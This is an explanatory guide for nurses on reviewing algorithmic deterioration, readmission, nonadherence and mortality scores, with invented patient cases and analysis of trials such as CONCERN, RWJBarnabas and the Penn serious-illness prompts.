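Mrs Abbott's readings all score 0 on NEWS2, but four are close to the point where they would start to score. She is pale and has left her tea. She has also passed very little urine since breakfast, and NEWS2 doesn't include urine output. Her daughter says she isn't herself.

The nurse repeats the readings, gets the same results and calls the surgical doctor anyway. She says she is worried and explains why, starting with the blood pressure, which is about 40 below normal for this patient. Saying only "I'm not happy with her" would be enough to justify the call, but the details make it harder for a busy doctor to delay coming. The doctor comes, orders a blood count and finds that Mrs Abbott is bleeding internally. If the count had been normal, the call would still have been right, given what the nurse knew.

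Nurses should expect some patients with low scores to deteriorate. When Stanford tested Epic's index on 6,232 hospital stays, 152 of them included an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a rapid response call. Holdsworth and colleagues report that the sensitivity was 20% at the threshold of 65, so the index would have missed about 120 of the 152 in the period when a warning was most useful.

### Nurses' worry as evidence

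On paper charts, a worried nurse might circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, electronic records have no equally visible substitute, and colleagues rarely read the comments nurses add to the chart. The paper also cites evidence that a nurse's concern is a valid reason to intervene before vital signs change. Rossetti and colleagues are more cautious about that evidence, noting that for years it ranked as expert opinion, the lowest grade.

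CONCERN, which uses nurses' charting as a sign of worry, was an attempt to do better. Gleason explains that a worried nurse takes vital signs more often and at odd times, such as the middle of the night, and gives more as-needed medicines. The developers trained a formula on 217,166 hospital stays to recognize such patterns and predict deterioration within 24 hours. The software updates the coloured icon on the patient list every hour, without interrupting anyone.

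The trial took place at four hospitals in two health systems in the northeastern United States, between October 2020 and October 2022. The researchers randomly assigned 37 wards and intensive care units to show the score and 37 to continue as usual. Neither group changed its policies on when to call for help. The trial included 60,893 stays by adults who had been in hospital for more than a day. It excluded specialty wards such as oncology, and patients in palliative care or with do-not-resuscitate orders.

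| Outcome | Score shown (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted ratio (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |
| Cardiopulmonary arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.84 (0.66–1.08) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 2,544 | 2,234 | 0.99 (0.93–1.05) |
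| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |

A ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common, or the stay shorter, where staff could see the score. The results for arrest and readmission could easily be due to chance. NEJM Clinician reports death rates of 0.55% where staff could see the score and 0.95% where they could not, or one death avoided for about every 250 patients.

This is a very large effect for a coloured icon, but the researchers recorded only the first event of each stay. A patient who died after moving to intensive care counts as a transfer, and one who died after developing sepsis counts as a case of sepsis, so 0.55% and 0.95% are not the total death rates. Since the wards with the score transferred more patients, more of their deaths could have been counted as transfers. The adjusted ratios work out to roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers than under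 usual care. Transfers could therefore explain the whole difference only if nearly every extra patient sent to intensive care had died, which is very unlikely. A count of all deaths would be better evidence than this estimate.

The rise in transfers surprised some readers, but the researchers see it as part of how the score works, since earlier intensive care can save patients who would otherwise have died on the ward. Liu, a physician who reviewed the trial for other clinicians, advises hospitals to add intensive care capacity before adopting the score. Still, the trial implies only about 20 to 35 extra transfers for every 10,000 patients, so a hospital that treats 10,000 patients a year might see two or three more a month.

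Several published figures are wrong or easy to misread. The trial report gives an 11.2% shorter stay, but its ratio and average stays both give about 8.6%. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* presents detection nearly two days earlier than usual as a trial finding, but the trial report credits that figure to earlier research. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* claims a 12% increase in the number of patients who left hospital alive. That can't be right, because 92% of usual-care patients already went home alive without any of the recorded events. The 12% seems to come from a measure of how quickly patients went home.

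The trial is still the best evidence that making nurses' worry visible can help patients. It doesn't show that CONCERN is better than a score based on vital signs, because no ward was assigned to one. It also doesn't test the review, since nobody recorded what nurses did when an icon turned red. The score may not transfer easily to other hospitals. Gleason notes that charting habits differ between hospitals, between wards and even between nurses on the same ward. The formula would have little data in a hospital where nurses chart as little as possible.

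A nurse like Mrs Abbott's helps her colleagues by charting the extra readings and a comment about the daughter's concern. These entries also provide useful data for any score that uses charting patterns. But other staff may not see them for hours, so she still has to call.

### The comparison around Stanford's threshold

Stanford's study comes closer to testing a bedside review, because its alert leads to one. ACSH's *The Epic Deterioration Index* reports that the Stanford researchers decided against a randomized trial because of ethical obstacles. They instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients on either side of a threshold. Such obstacles don't always prevent a randomized trial, since the CONCERN team got approval to randomize whole wards.

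Patients whose scores peak at 64 and 66 are about equally sick, but only a score of 65 or higher triggers an alert. Without the alert, the chance of a bad outcome should rise smoothly with the score. If it drops suddenly at 65, the alert and the response to it are the likely reason, since little else changes at that point.

Patients just past the threshold seemed less likely to need an escalation of care. The Hospitalist gives the study's size as 9,938 patients, but most of the information comes from those with scores near 65, so the estimate is much less precise than that number suggests. The finding also applies only to those patients. Someone who scores 90 may be so obviously ill that the alert adds nothing. The design also can't separate the effect of the alert from that of the meeting, so a good checklist might work just as well without the software.

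Holdsworth and colleagues originally planned to alert only physicians and then add nurses ward by ward, which could have shown how much difference the nurses made. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* instead compares patients by score, so it does not measure the nurses' contribution separately.

### Automatic calls at RWJBarnabas

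RWJBarnabas Health, a large health system in New Jersey, sends Epic's highest scores directly to the rapid response team. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* describes how a committee at the system's main hospital chose to alert that team rather than the bedside nurse or the attending physician. The committee checked how often alerts fired and whether they fired for the right patients before setting a green band for scores up to 30, a yellow band from 31 to 59 and a red band from 60.

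The system's study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals (RWJBarnabas Health, 2026). After the change, their death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

The researchers also adjusted for differences between the earlier and later patients and found an odds ratio of 0.82. (The odds are the number who died divided by the number who survived.) Without adjustment, the ratio works out to 0.76, so part of the fall in deaths came from differences in the patients, and the later group was probably less sick. Applying the adjusted ratio to the original death rate gives about 19.8% rather than 18.6%, which would still be about one fewer death for every 30 high-risk patients.

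A before-and-after study can't show what would have happened without the alerts. Over the same period a hospital may hire more nurses, treat sepsis faster or see a wave of respiratory infections end. The programme also included training. The mix of patients scored as high-risk can change too. If staff start charting more thoroughly, the software may find more abnormal entries and push somewhat healthier patients past 60. The death rate in the red band would then fall even if no additional lives were saved.

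Patients who scored just below 60 got no automatic call, and their mortality reportedly did not change. A general improvement in care is therefore a less likely explanation, since it should have helped them too. A change that helped only the sickest patients, such as better intensive care, is still possible. Fewer patients die at scores below 60, so a small improvement among them would also be harder to detect.

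The alerts probably helped, but by how much is uncertain. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* credits the combination of training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications, so a hospital that buys the same software without the other measures shouldn't expect the same result.

The claims from St. Luke's, the Pennsylvania system that sends scores above 60 to a remote nurse, are weaker. According to the system's own figures for 2022 to 2024, reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer, cardiac arrests fell 34%, emergency transfers to intensive care fell 12%, and survival after cardiac arrest rose from 24% to 36%. Together, the arrest and survival figures would mean about 44% fewer deaths after an arrest. But the article gives no comparison group and no adjustment for how sick the patients were, and the pandemic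 was still affecting hospitals in 2022. These figures could give a reviewer reason to ask St. Luke's for its data.

Stanford's favourable result was fewer escalations of care, while RWJBarnabas had fewer deaths but more rapid response calls. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* also links real-time alerts to more escalation and fewer deaths. A hospital can't judge its alerts by counting escalations alone, because a rise could mean earlier rescue or unnecessary visits, and a fall could mean better prevention or missed patients.

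### Do only high-risk patients benefit?

*AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, November 2026) summarizes a study from *The Lancet Digital Health* that covered about 2.1 million hospital stays at 15 Danish hospitals between 2018 and 2023. The researchers compared NEWS with a learned score that also used laboratory results and medical history, and with a simplified NEWS that left out blood pressure and temperature. They counted how many deaths within 24 hours each score correctly predicted.

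| Patients | Learned score compared with NEWS | Simplified NEWS compared with NEWS |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS 0–4 | 0.9 more per 10,000 | 0.1 fewer per 10,000 |
| NEWS 7 or more | 78.1 more per 10,000 | 60.2 fewer per 10,000 |

Across all patients, the learned score correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000. The gain is small among low-risk patients mainly because few of them die within a day.

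Yesil's title overstates the evidence. The study used past records to count correct predictions, but a correct prediction helps a patient only if it changes her care. A patient with a NEWS of 7 should already be getting an emergency assessment, so another warning may add little. An extra warning about a patient with a NEWS of 2 would be rarer but might be the first that staff received. The count also leaves out patients who deteriorated and survived, although early warnings are meant to help more patients survive.

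Yesil suggests that hospitals use simplified scoring for low-risk patients to save nurses time. Mrs Abbott's case shows why dropping a measurement can be dangerous. Her blood pressure added no points, so leaving it out would not have changed her score, but the nurse would have lost the best evidence that something was wrong.

### When the alert bypasses the ward nurse

At RWJBarnabas, the score changes who comes to the bed, and a clinician examines the patient before her treatment changes. RWJBarnabas Health describes the automatic notification as a way for critical-care staff to assess the patient quickly and decide whether she needs anything further. The automatic calls can still seem to conflict with the requirement that a nurse review a score before it guides care, because the ward nurse may learn of the alert only when the team walks in. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered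 rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes the software as activating the team automatically, but fewer than four in ten high-risk stays included a rapid response call after the change, so staff evidently didn't make a call for every red score.

An automatic call therefore meets the main purpose of the requirement, but not its wording if the hospital's policy names the ward nurse. It would meet neither the purpose nor the wording if the score also triggered treatment, for example by ordering fluids or antibiotics that staff gave without examining the patient.

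Bypassing the nurse still has drawbacks. In Mr Doyle's case, the rapid response team would have rushed to a patient who was well enough to eat lunch, when his own nurse could have found the typing error in two minutes. The team also lacks things the bedside nurse may know, such as a patient's usual blood pressure or what her daughter said that morning. Kaiser Permanente's remote screening uses more of that knowledge because the rapid response nurse plans the next steps with the bedside team.

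The software would not have called anyone for Mrs Abbott. Patients in the green and yellow bands depend on a nurse to notice a problem and call, and some will be sicker than their scores suggest. A hospital with automatic calls should tell its nurses plainly that they can call the same team themselves at any score. When the software calls, the team should first ask the ward nurse what has changed and what the patient has agreed to. The nurse should stay for the assessment if her other patients are safe.

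## Reviewing readmission and nonadherence scores when planning discharge

Before patients go home, the hospital decides what help each will get afterwards, such as a follow-up call, a home visit, a pharmacist's review of their medicines or a ride to the clinic. Most hospitals can't offer all of this to everyone, so they use readmission scores to help choose who gets it. Nonadherence scores, which predict missed appointments or untaken medicines, guide some of the same choices. A clinic can also use them to double-book a patient's appointment, giving someone else the same time in case the patient doesn't come.

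The nurse has more time for this review than for a deterioration alert, and she can usually talk to the patient about it. But she is less likely to find out about a mistake. If Mrs Hall goes home without a visit she needed and gets worse, a different hospital may admit her.

### Mrs Hall's LACE score

The best-known point score for readmission is LACE, which van Walraven, Dhalla and colleagues (2010) introduced in *Derivation and validation of an index to predict early death*. They followed 4,812 patients discharged from 11 Ontario hospitals, and 8% died or had an unplanned readmission within 30 days. Of the 48 facts they collected about each patient and stay, only four independently predicted death or unplanned readmission. Mrs Hall has recovered from her chest infection and is going home after eight days.

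| Part of the score | Points | Mrs Hall | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L**ength of stay | 1 per day up to 3 days; 4 for 4–6 days; 5 for 7–13 days; 7 for 14 or more | 8 days | 5 |
| **A**cuity | 3 for an emergency admission | Emergency | 3 |
| **C**omorbidity, by the Charlson index (a weighted count of serious illnesses) | Same as the index up to 3; 5 if the index is 4 or more | Diabetes (1) and a past heart attack (1) | 2 |
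| **E**mergency department visits in the six months before admission | 1 per visit, up to 4 | One | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **11** |

Hospitals commonly treat a total of 10 or more as high risk. Mrs Hall's score of 11 has an expected risk of 14.4%, so about six in seven patients with that score should survive the month without being readmitted.

A nurse can check this sum in a minute. The visit that led to the present admission doesn't count under E, and including it by mistake would raise Mrs Hall's total to 12 and her expected risk to 17%. If nobody had entered the old heart attack in her list of diagnoses, software that reads the list would give her 10. A patient who stays a seventh day while the hospital arranges a carer gains a point for length of stay, although the carer probably makes her safer at home.

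Another point score, the simplified HOSPITAL score, puts Mrs Hall in its low-risk group. According to *Effectiveness of Transition Care Intervention Targeted to High-Risk Patients*, the score gives points for cancer, low haemoglobin, low sodium, an emergency admission, earlier admissions and a stay of at least eight days. Mrs Hall's blood tests are normal and she had no other admission in the past year, so she scores 3, and high risk starts at 4. Both totals are correct, but the two scores give different results because HOSPITAL gives no points for diabetes or a past heart attack.

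A learned score uses much more of the chart than LACE and can run throughout the stay, whereas LACE needs the final length of stay. El Morr, Ginsburg and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the Performance of a Modified LACE Index (LACE-rt)*, report that a Toronto hospital had to modify LACE to use it in real time. A learned score might put Mrs Hall's risk at 9% or 22%, but her nurse couldn't redo the calculation and could only check the main factors, if the software shows them.

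The extra data seem to add little accuracy. LACE had an AUROC of 0.68 in a test on a million Ontario discharges, and Epic's readmission score averaged 0.70 in outside tests. *AI/ML driven prediction of COPD exacerbations and readmissions* pooled results for machine-learning readmission scores in patients with chronic lung disease and found an AUROC of 0.73, about the same as the figure it cites for LACE in mixed groups of patients. *LACE Index to Predict the High Risk of 30-Day Readmission* (Rajaguru, Han and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 16 studies but gives the range of AUROCs as 0.55–0.81 in one place and 0.51–0.72 in another, so a hospital shouldn't rely on either range.

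### Why readmission is hard to predict

Mrs Hall's LACE score would be the same whether she lived with a son who cooks for her or alone on the third floor with a broken lift. *Heart Failure Readmission Prevention Strategies* points out that LACE leaves out social support, memory and thinking, depression, nutrition and whether patients take their medicines. According to *Risk factors for medication-related short-term readmissions in adults*, patients are more likely to return if they are homeless, widowed or living in a poor neighbourhood, but researchers have not studied such factors enough.

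Adding social information to a readmission score hasn't reliably made it much more accurate. *Impact of social determinants of health on improving the LACE index* added individual and community data for 316,558 patients in Maryland, and the AUROC rose only from 0.698 to 0.708. A 2026 study, *Leveraging a machine learning model to predict hospital readmission risk*, reports a substantial improvement, but the Maryland result is safer to rely on because it covers a whole state's hospital patients.

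One likely reason for the small gain is that records describe people's circumstances badly. A postcode can't show whether a particular patient has a car. *Patient-Reported Social and Behavioral Determinants of Health and Estimated Risk of Hospitalization* asked 4,685 high-risk American veterans about their circumstances, and adding their answers improved on a formula that used health records alone. Even a correct entry may measure the wrong thing. In the Ontario study, 24% of the patients who died or were readmitted lived alone, compared with 23% of the rest. It may matter less whether Mrs Hall lives alone than whether anybody will notice that she is getting worse.

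Readmission also depends on what happens after the patient leaves, such as whether her doctor has an open appointment the following week. Fewer than 20% of readmissions are for the same acute problem as the first stay, according to research cited in *Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk* (Donzé, John and colleagues, 2023).

A low score is therefore only weak evidence that a patient will avoid readmission. *Applicability of a previously validated readmission predictive index in medical patients* covered 127,550 patients in Singapore. Of those with a LACE score of 10 or more, 18% had an unplanned readmission within 30 days, compared with 5% of the rest. But only 16% of patients scored that high, so nearly six in ten of the readmissions came from the lower group. A hospital that helped only high scorers would have missed most of the patients who were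 readmitted.

### Nurses' predictions compared with LACE

Nurses and LACE seem to predict readmission about equally well, but neither is very accurate. In *Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions*, Miller, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) asked staff at one academic hospital to estimate each patient's chance of returning. Of 359 patients, 78 returned within 30 days. The AUROC was 0.69 for senior physicians, 0.64 for trainee physicians, 0.63 for nurses and 0.62 for LACE, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Nurses also overestimated the risk, giving an average of 40% to patients who returned and 31% to those who didn't, when the actual readmission rate was 22%.

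Miller and colleagues conclude that LACE improved trainees' predictions of readmission but added nothing to those of nurses or senior physicians. Their data don't support so firm a conclusion about nurses. After adjusting for the nurse's estimate, each additional LACE point was associated with about 10% higher odds of readmission, the same increase as for trainees. The result for nurses was less certain because a third of their estimates were missing.

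A smaller study of primary care physicians, *Predicting hospital readmission risk*, slightly favours the score. Readmission rates were 9%, 15% and 25% among patients with low, medium and high risk LACE scores, and 12%, 14% and 21% among patients the physicians placed in the same categories. Because the evidence is weak on both sides, it makes sense to treat either a high score or a nurse's concern as a reason to look into what the patient needs.

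### Trials of discharge support aimed by a score

Identifying patients at high risk helps only if the hospital can then do something that keeps them well. Donzé and colleagues tested one approach at four Swiss hospitals, with 1,386 patients who scored at least 4 on the simplified HOSPITAL score. Half of them, chosen at random, got help from a trained discharge nurse, who checked their medicine lists, spent 15 minutes teaching them about their illnesses, planned a visit to their own doctor within a week, and phoned them on about days 3 and 14.

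The nurses delivered nearly all of this help, but it didn't work. Within 30 days, 21% of the patients who got it had died or had an unplanned readmission, compared with 19% of those who got usual care. The plausible range for the difference runs from 2.5 percentage points better to 5.9 worse, which rules out the hoped-for 25% relative reduction. More patients died with the help (32 against 18), but that could be chance, since it was one of many comparisons.

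Patients in the two groups saw their own doctors about equally often, so the calls didn't seem to increase these visits, which was one of the main ways they might have helped. The score may also have selected people whose readmissions nobody could prevent, since it gives 2 points for cancer and 43% of the patients had active cancer. The trial also excluded 644 people who had cognitive impairment or couldn't consent, some of whom might have gained the most from a nurse's call.

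*Transitional care for the highest risk patients* reports a similar result from Singapore. Its 840 patients had LACE scores of at least 10 and two or more unscheduled readmissions in the previous 90 days. Team follow-up with an early clinic visit didn't significantly reduce readmissions, although patients were more satisfied.

Both trials show that a hospital can't assume it has prevented readmissions just because it phoned everyone with a high score. The score estimates how likely a patient is to return, not whether a phone call would prevent it. Neither trial shows that discharge support is useless, or that a nurse's judgment would have worked better than the score.

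### What a nonadherence score measures

"Nonadherence" covers at least three different events, and the data behind each can mislead in its own way.

| Event predicted | Usual data | What the data can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Missed appointment | Scheduling records, such as past no-shows and how far ahead the patient booked | Why the patient didn't come |
| Unfilled or late prescription | Pharmacy and insurance records | Medicines bought elsewhere, or a doctor's instruction to stop |
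| Dose not taken | Electronic pill bottles that record each opening | Whether the patient swallowed the tablet |

A patient can do badly on one of these and well on another. For example, someone who can't get to the clinic may still take every tablet. A nurse who sees "high nonadherence risk" therefore has to find out which event the score predicts to know what to ask.

Missed-appointment scores partly reflect how the clinic runs, including waits that patients can't shorten. HealthDay's *Model developed for predicting missed appointments in primary care* reports that the strongest predictor in a study of over 1.1 million primary care appointments was the number of days between booking and visit. *Development of an evidence-based model for predicting patient, provider, and appointment factors* describes a score that uses the patient's language, ethnicity, insurance and postcode, as well as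 details of the doctor. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* notes that missed visits can result from barriers to access, and that some clinics respond with fines. A fine makes the next visit harder for a patient who missed the last one because she couldn't afford the bus.

The reason for a missed visit often never reaches the record. Flagel (2026), in *Prediction without intervention*, points out that patients answer automated reminders with messages such as "I do not have transportation," and that health systems discard almost all of this information. The missed visit stays in the chart, and because past no-shows are among the strongest predictors of future ones, it raises the patient's score for later appointments, including those at clinics where staff do not know about the transportation problem.

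The same thing can happen with words. A nurse writes "nonadherent" after a patient runs out of tablets, a doctor copies it into the discharge summary, and the next team reads it as a description of the patient's character. That team might rule out a treatment that needs regular blood tests because it expects her to miss them. Miller and colleagues' study gives a small reason to distrust the label. The 40 patients whom nurses described as adhering poorly weren't clearly more likely to be readmitted, and the nurses' predictions for them were no better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.50). For the 44 patients whom nurses thought had a poor understanding of their illness, the AUROC was 0.78. Both groups are too small to settle anything, but a nurse can at least respond to the second label by explaining the illness again.

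### Reminder calls and double bookings

Calls to patients chosen with a missed-appointment score have a better record than discharge support for patients chosen with a readmission score. Flagel describes two randomized studies. In one, at an academic primary care practice, calls to patients with a predicted risk above 15% cut missed visits from 29.2% to 22.8%, which is one more kept appointment for about every 16 patients assigned a call. In the other, at a health system that serves many poor patients, missed visits fell from 36% to 33% overall and from 42% to 36% among Black patients, which narrowed the racial gap.

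A reminder call probably works better here because it only has to remind patients of the appointment or give them a chance to reschedule. Still, no study has compared calling high scorers with calling everyone, so it is unclear how much the score itself helps. Automated texts are cheap enough to send to all patients. A score makes more sense for deciding who gets expensive help, such as a worker who arranges transport. In the one trial of such workers that Flagel cites, patients missed 45% fewer appointments.

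Clinics can use the same prediction to double-book slots, so that a missed appointment doesn't waste their time. Suppose two patients share a slot and each has a predicted 40% chance of not coming. If they act independently, both will turn up 36% of the time, and one of them will have to wait. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, which tested Epic's score at 12 Texas clinics, found that the score overestimated the risk for high-risk patients. If the true chance in the example were 30%, both patients would turn up 49% of the time.

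These waits wouldn't fall equally on all patients. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* explains that where Black patients have lower predicted chances of attending, software that double-books the patients least likely to attend is likely to produce a racial disparity. Leaving race out of the formula wouldn't necessarily help, because past missed visits and postcodes can carry much of the same information. A patient who waits an hour for a double-booked slot also has a reason to skip her next appointment, and skipping it would raise her score again.

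At least one American academic health system has rejected double-booking as unfair and tried extra outreach instead. Flagel reports that missed visits there fell by an average of 9% across 12 clinics from the year before, though the study had no control group. The vendor's formula used ethnicity, religion and financial class.

A hospital can't judge whether a score is fair until it knows what a high score leads to, because the same error can help or hurt a group, depending on how the score is used. In Texas, Epic's predictions for Black patients were about 14% too low on average. This error would spare some Black patients a wait if the clinic double-books high scorers, but it would keep some from getting a call if the clinic phones high scorers.

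### When cost stands in for need

The best-known case of a score leading to too little help for one group is the algorithm, described earlier, that was used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' costs, and so underestimated how sick Black patients were. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) found that correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

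The algorithm predicted cost reasonably well, but its developers had chosen the wrong outcome to predict, so better data or a better formula wouldn't have solved the problem.

Under American anti-discrimination law, hospitals are now expected to look for tools that could discriminate in this way. Some newer scores predict something closer to need than cost. UC Davis's model for choosing care-management patients, for example, predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits. But hospital use is an imperfect measure of illness. A patient with no regular doctor can get four LACE points for using the emergency department for minor problems, while one who stays at home because she fears the bill gets none for emergency visits. A nurse who finds that a patient has been avoiding care should treat that patient's low score as unreliable.

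### The review before discharge

Mr Grant, an invented patient, is 58 and going home after treatment for heart failure. The software gives him a 45% chance of missing his follow-up visit on Tuesday and marks him as unlikely to take his medicines. His nurse learns more by asking what made it hard to come last time and what would make it hard this time. If she only told him how important the visit is and asked whether he'll come, he would probably say yes. After hearing his answers, she goes through the entries behind the score with him.

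| What the record shows | What Mr Grant says | What the nurse does |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a clinic visit in March | He was a patient on this ward that day | Checks the dates and has the entry corrected |
| Missed two visits at 8 am | The first bus gets in at 8.40 | Books an afternoon visit, or transport |
| Collected his water tablets three weeks late | He took half doses until payday | Tells the doctor about the half doses and asks the pharmacist about a cheaper supply |
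| Hasn't collected his cholesterol tablets since May | They made his legs ache and he doesn't want them | Tells the doctor, and charts his decision and the reason |

A reminder call wouldn't have solved any of these problems. In the first three rows, Mr Grant was willing but unable. In the last, he decided not to take the tablets, which he is entitled to do if he understands the risk. The doctor may be able to offer a different medicine, but the nurse shouldn't arrange transport or a payment plan for tablets he has declined. The distinction isn't always clear. If he skips his water tablet on clinic days because there is no toilet on the bus, he is choosing to skip it, but a later dose might solve the problem.

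The nurse should chart the reason instead of the label "nonadherent." If she writes "took half doses because of cost," the next team will know what to fix. She may not be able to change the score itself, since the software might not use her note. She should therefore also tell the clinic that the March entry was wrong and ask it not to double-book the patient.

Ideally, staff would use a high score only to give a patient more help. That is easy when the help is a phone call, but a hospital that can make ten home visits a week can't visit thirty patients, and choosing the ten with the highest scores denies visits to the other twenty. The hospital can still avoid letting the score alone decide who gets help. Every patient should get the ordinary parts of a good discharge, such as a correct medicine list and a follow-up appointment, whatever their score. A nurse should be able to add a patient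 with a low score to the list for extra help. When there isn't enough extra help for everyone on the list, staff should compare what it would change for each patient. If one ride to Tuesday's clinic is left, it should go to Mr Grant ahead of a patient with a higher score whose son can drive her.

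## Reviewing a mortality score before talking about end-of-life care

A high mortality score can lead to extra help for a patient. A doctor might ask her what she wants from treatment, or staff might call in the palliative care team, which relieves symptoms and supports seriously ill people while their other treatment continues. But staff can also read the score as a reason to do less for her, and the nurse's review has to prevent that.

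### Death in this admission or within months

Some scores estimate a patient's chance of dying before leaving hospital, while others cover much longer periods. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* describes models that predict death over periods ranging from 30 days to 15 months. Epic's end-of-life index predicts death within a year (Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran, 2025, *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*).

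A patient's short-term and long-term risks of dying can differ widely. A young man with septic shock might have a 30% chance of dying this week but a normal life expectancy if he survives. A woman with slowly spreading cancer who comes in for a blood transfusion might have a 1% chance of dying during the stay and a 50% chance of dying within six months. He needs treatment immediately, while she has time to think about what matters to her, talk to her family and choose someone to speak for her.

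Hospitals mostly use scores that predict death over a longer period to prompt conversations about end-of-life care. A patient who is likely to die within days may be too ill to take part, and *Impact of a virtual nurse-led Early paLlIative Care IntervenTion (ELICIT)* notes that relatives and other stand-ins wrongly predict what patients would want. A short-term score may also add little to what doctors already know. In *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions*, researchers told hospital doctors the 30-day mortality risk of 42 patients transferred to them, and the doctors agreed that all 42 were at risk of dying in hospital.

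### What a 40% risk means

Mr Lewis, an invented patient, is 70 and in hospital with pneumonia. He had surgery for lung cancer three years ago. The software gives him a 40% risk of dying within six months. If the score is well calibrated, about 40 of every 100 patients with that risk will die within six months, but the score can't show whether Mr Lewis will be one of them.

If the hospital withheld intensive care from all 100 patients because they were "dying", it would be wrong about the 60 expected to survive. It could also be wrong about some of the other 40, since a treatment might have given them extra months or made them more comfortable. The 40% describes what happened to similar patients under whatever care they received, so it doesn't show how much any treatment would change his chances.

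A 40% risk of death is a good reason to offer Mr Lewis a conversation about end-of-life care, though a very poor basis for deciding its outcome, which requires much more certainty. If he lives another five years, he will have lost half an hour and perhaps had an upsetting afternoon, but his family will know what he wants.

### Why prompt clinicians at all

Clinicians often discuss end-of-life care late or not at all. Poco, Shah and Malhotra (2026), in *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, list little training, competing work and fear of distressing the patient as the usual reasons. The University of Pennsylvania's PAIR Center says that many patients with life-limiting illness never get palliative care, and that those who do usually get it in their last weeks or days.

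Doctors also misjudge who is likely to die soon. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which cancer doctors correctly identified fewer than half of their patients who would die within 6 to 12 months. The software's list can include patients whom a busy or hopeful doctor would have missed.

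### The University of Pennsylvania trials

Manz and colleagues tested such a list at nine cancer clinics in 2019, with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. The clinicians were doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. All were trained to hold a "serious illness conversation", a structured talk about what the patient understands, hopes for and would accept. A machine-learning model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days.

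Every week, clinicians got an email comparing their number of conversations with their colleagues' and listing up to six patients with the highest risks, all at least 10%. On the morning of the visit, a text message reminded them to consider a conversation, unless they had opted out for that patient. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic starts without the prompts and groups of clinics switch to them at randomly assigned times. Before a clinic switched, the software identified its high-risk patients without notifying clinicians, so the researchers could compare similar patients with and without the prompts.

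Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, reported the results after 40 weeks.

| Outcome | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by flagged patients with a recorded conversation | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Visits by unflagged patients with a recorded conversation | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Patients who died after a recorded conversation, among all who died | 19.5% | 31.4% |
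| Chemotherapy or immunotherapy in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Hospice care before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |

The rise in conversations is convincing, but the fall in late cancer treatment is less certain. After adjusting for clinic and time period, the researchers estimated that the prompts cut the odds of such treatment by three-quarters. That is a far larger effect than the raw percentages suggest, and only 24 patients in the comparison group had received the treatment. From week 17 every clinic had the prompts, which left no unprompted group for comparison. The measures in the last three rows barely changed.

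By the end of follow-up, 35% of the flagged patients had died, so about two in three were still alive. Only 3.4% of the unflagged patients had died, but there were so many of them that they accounted for 44% of all deaths. Patients who want to talk about the future should therefore be able to do so without being flagged first.

The prompts also influenced some physicians more than others. One of the investigators said in Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations* that a small number of enthusiastic physicians produced most of the increase, while others doubted that the flagged patients were at high risk.

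*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) reports a second trial, which kept the text reminders for everyone and randomly added comparisons with colleagues, a short questionnaire to prepare the patient, or both. Among 4,450 high-risk patients, 11.2% had a recorded conversation within six months with reminders alone and 14.1% with both additions. Neither addition helped by itself. Palliative care referrals stayed at about 8%, and aggressive treatment near death did not clearly change. More than 80% of patients still had no recorded conversation, so the benefit of reminders alone seems to level off quite early.

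Of the 1,166 patients who answered the questionnaire, 88% wanted to know "all the details" and 62% would go through "everything" for a chance to live longer. Staff will often be wrong if they assume, when reviewing a score, that a patient with a high one wants less treatment.

### Trials since 2025, and nurses as recipients

Prompts to hospital doctors have had a smaller effect. Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning*, randomly assigned 70 doctors at an academic hospital to get an email and a page about patients with a high risk of death within 30 days and six months, or to get neither. The notified doctors recorded a conversation with 34.7% of these patients, compared with 19.6% in the other group. Counts that included conversations recorded by any clinician were 52.8% and 42.8%, a difference that could be due to chance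 with only 314 patients. Some of the notified doctors may have held conversations that a colleague would otherwise have held.
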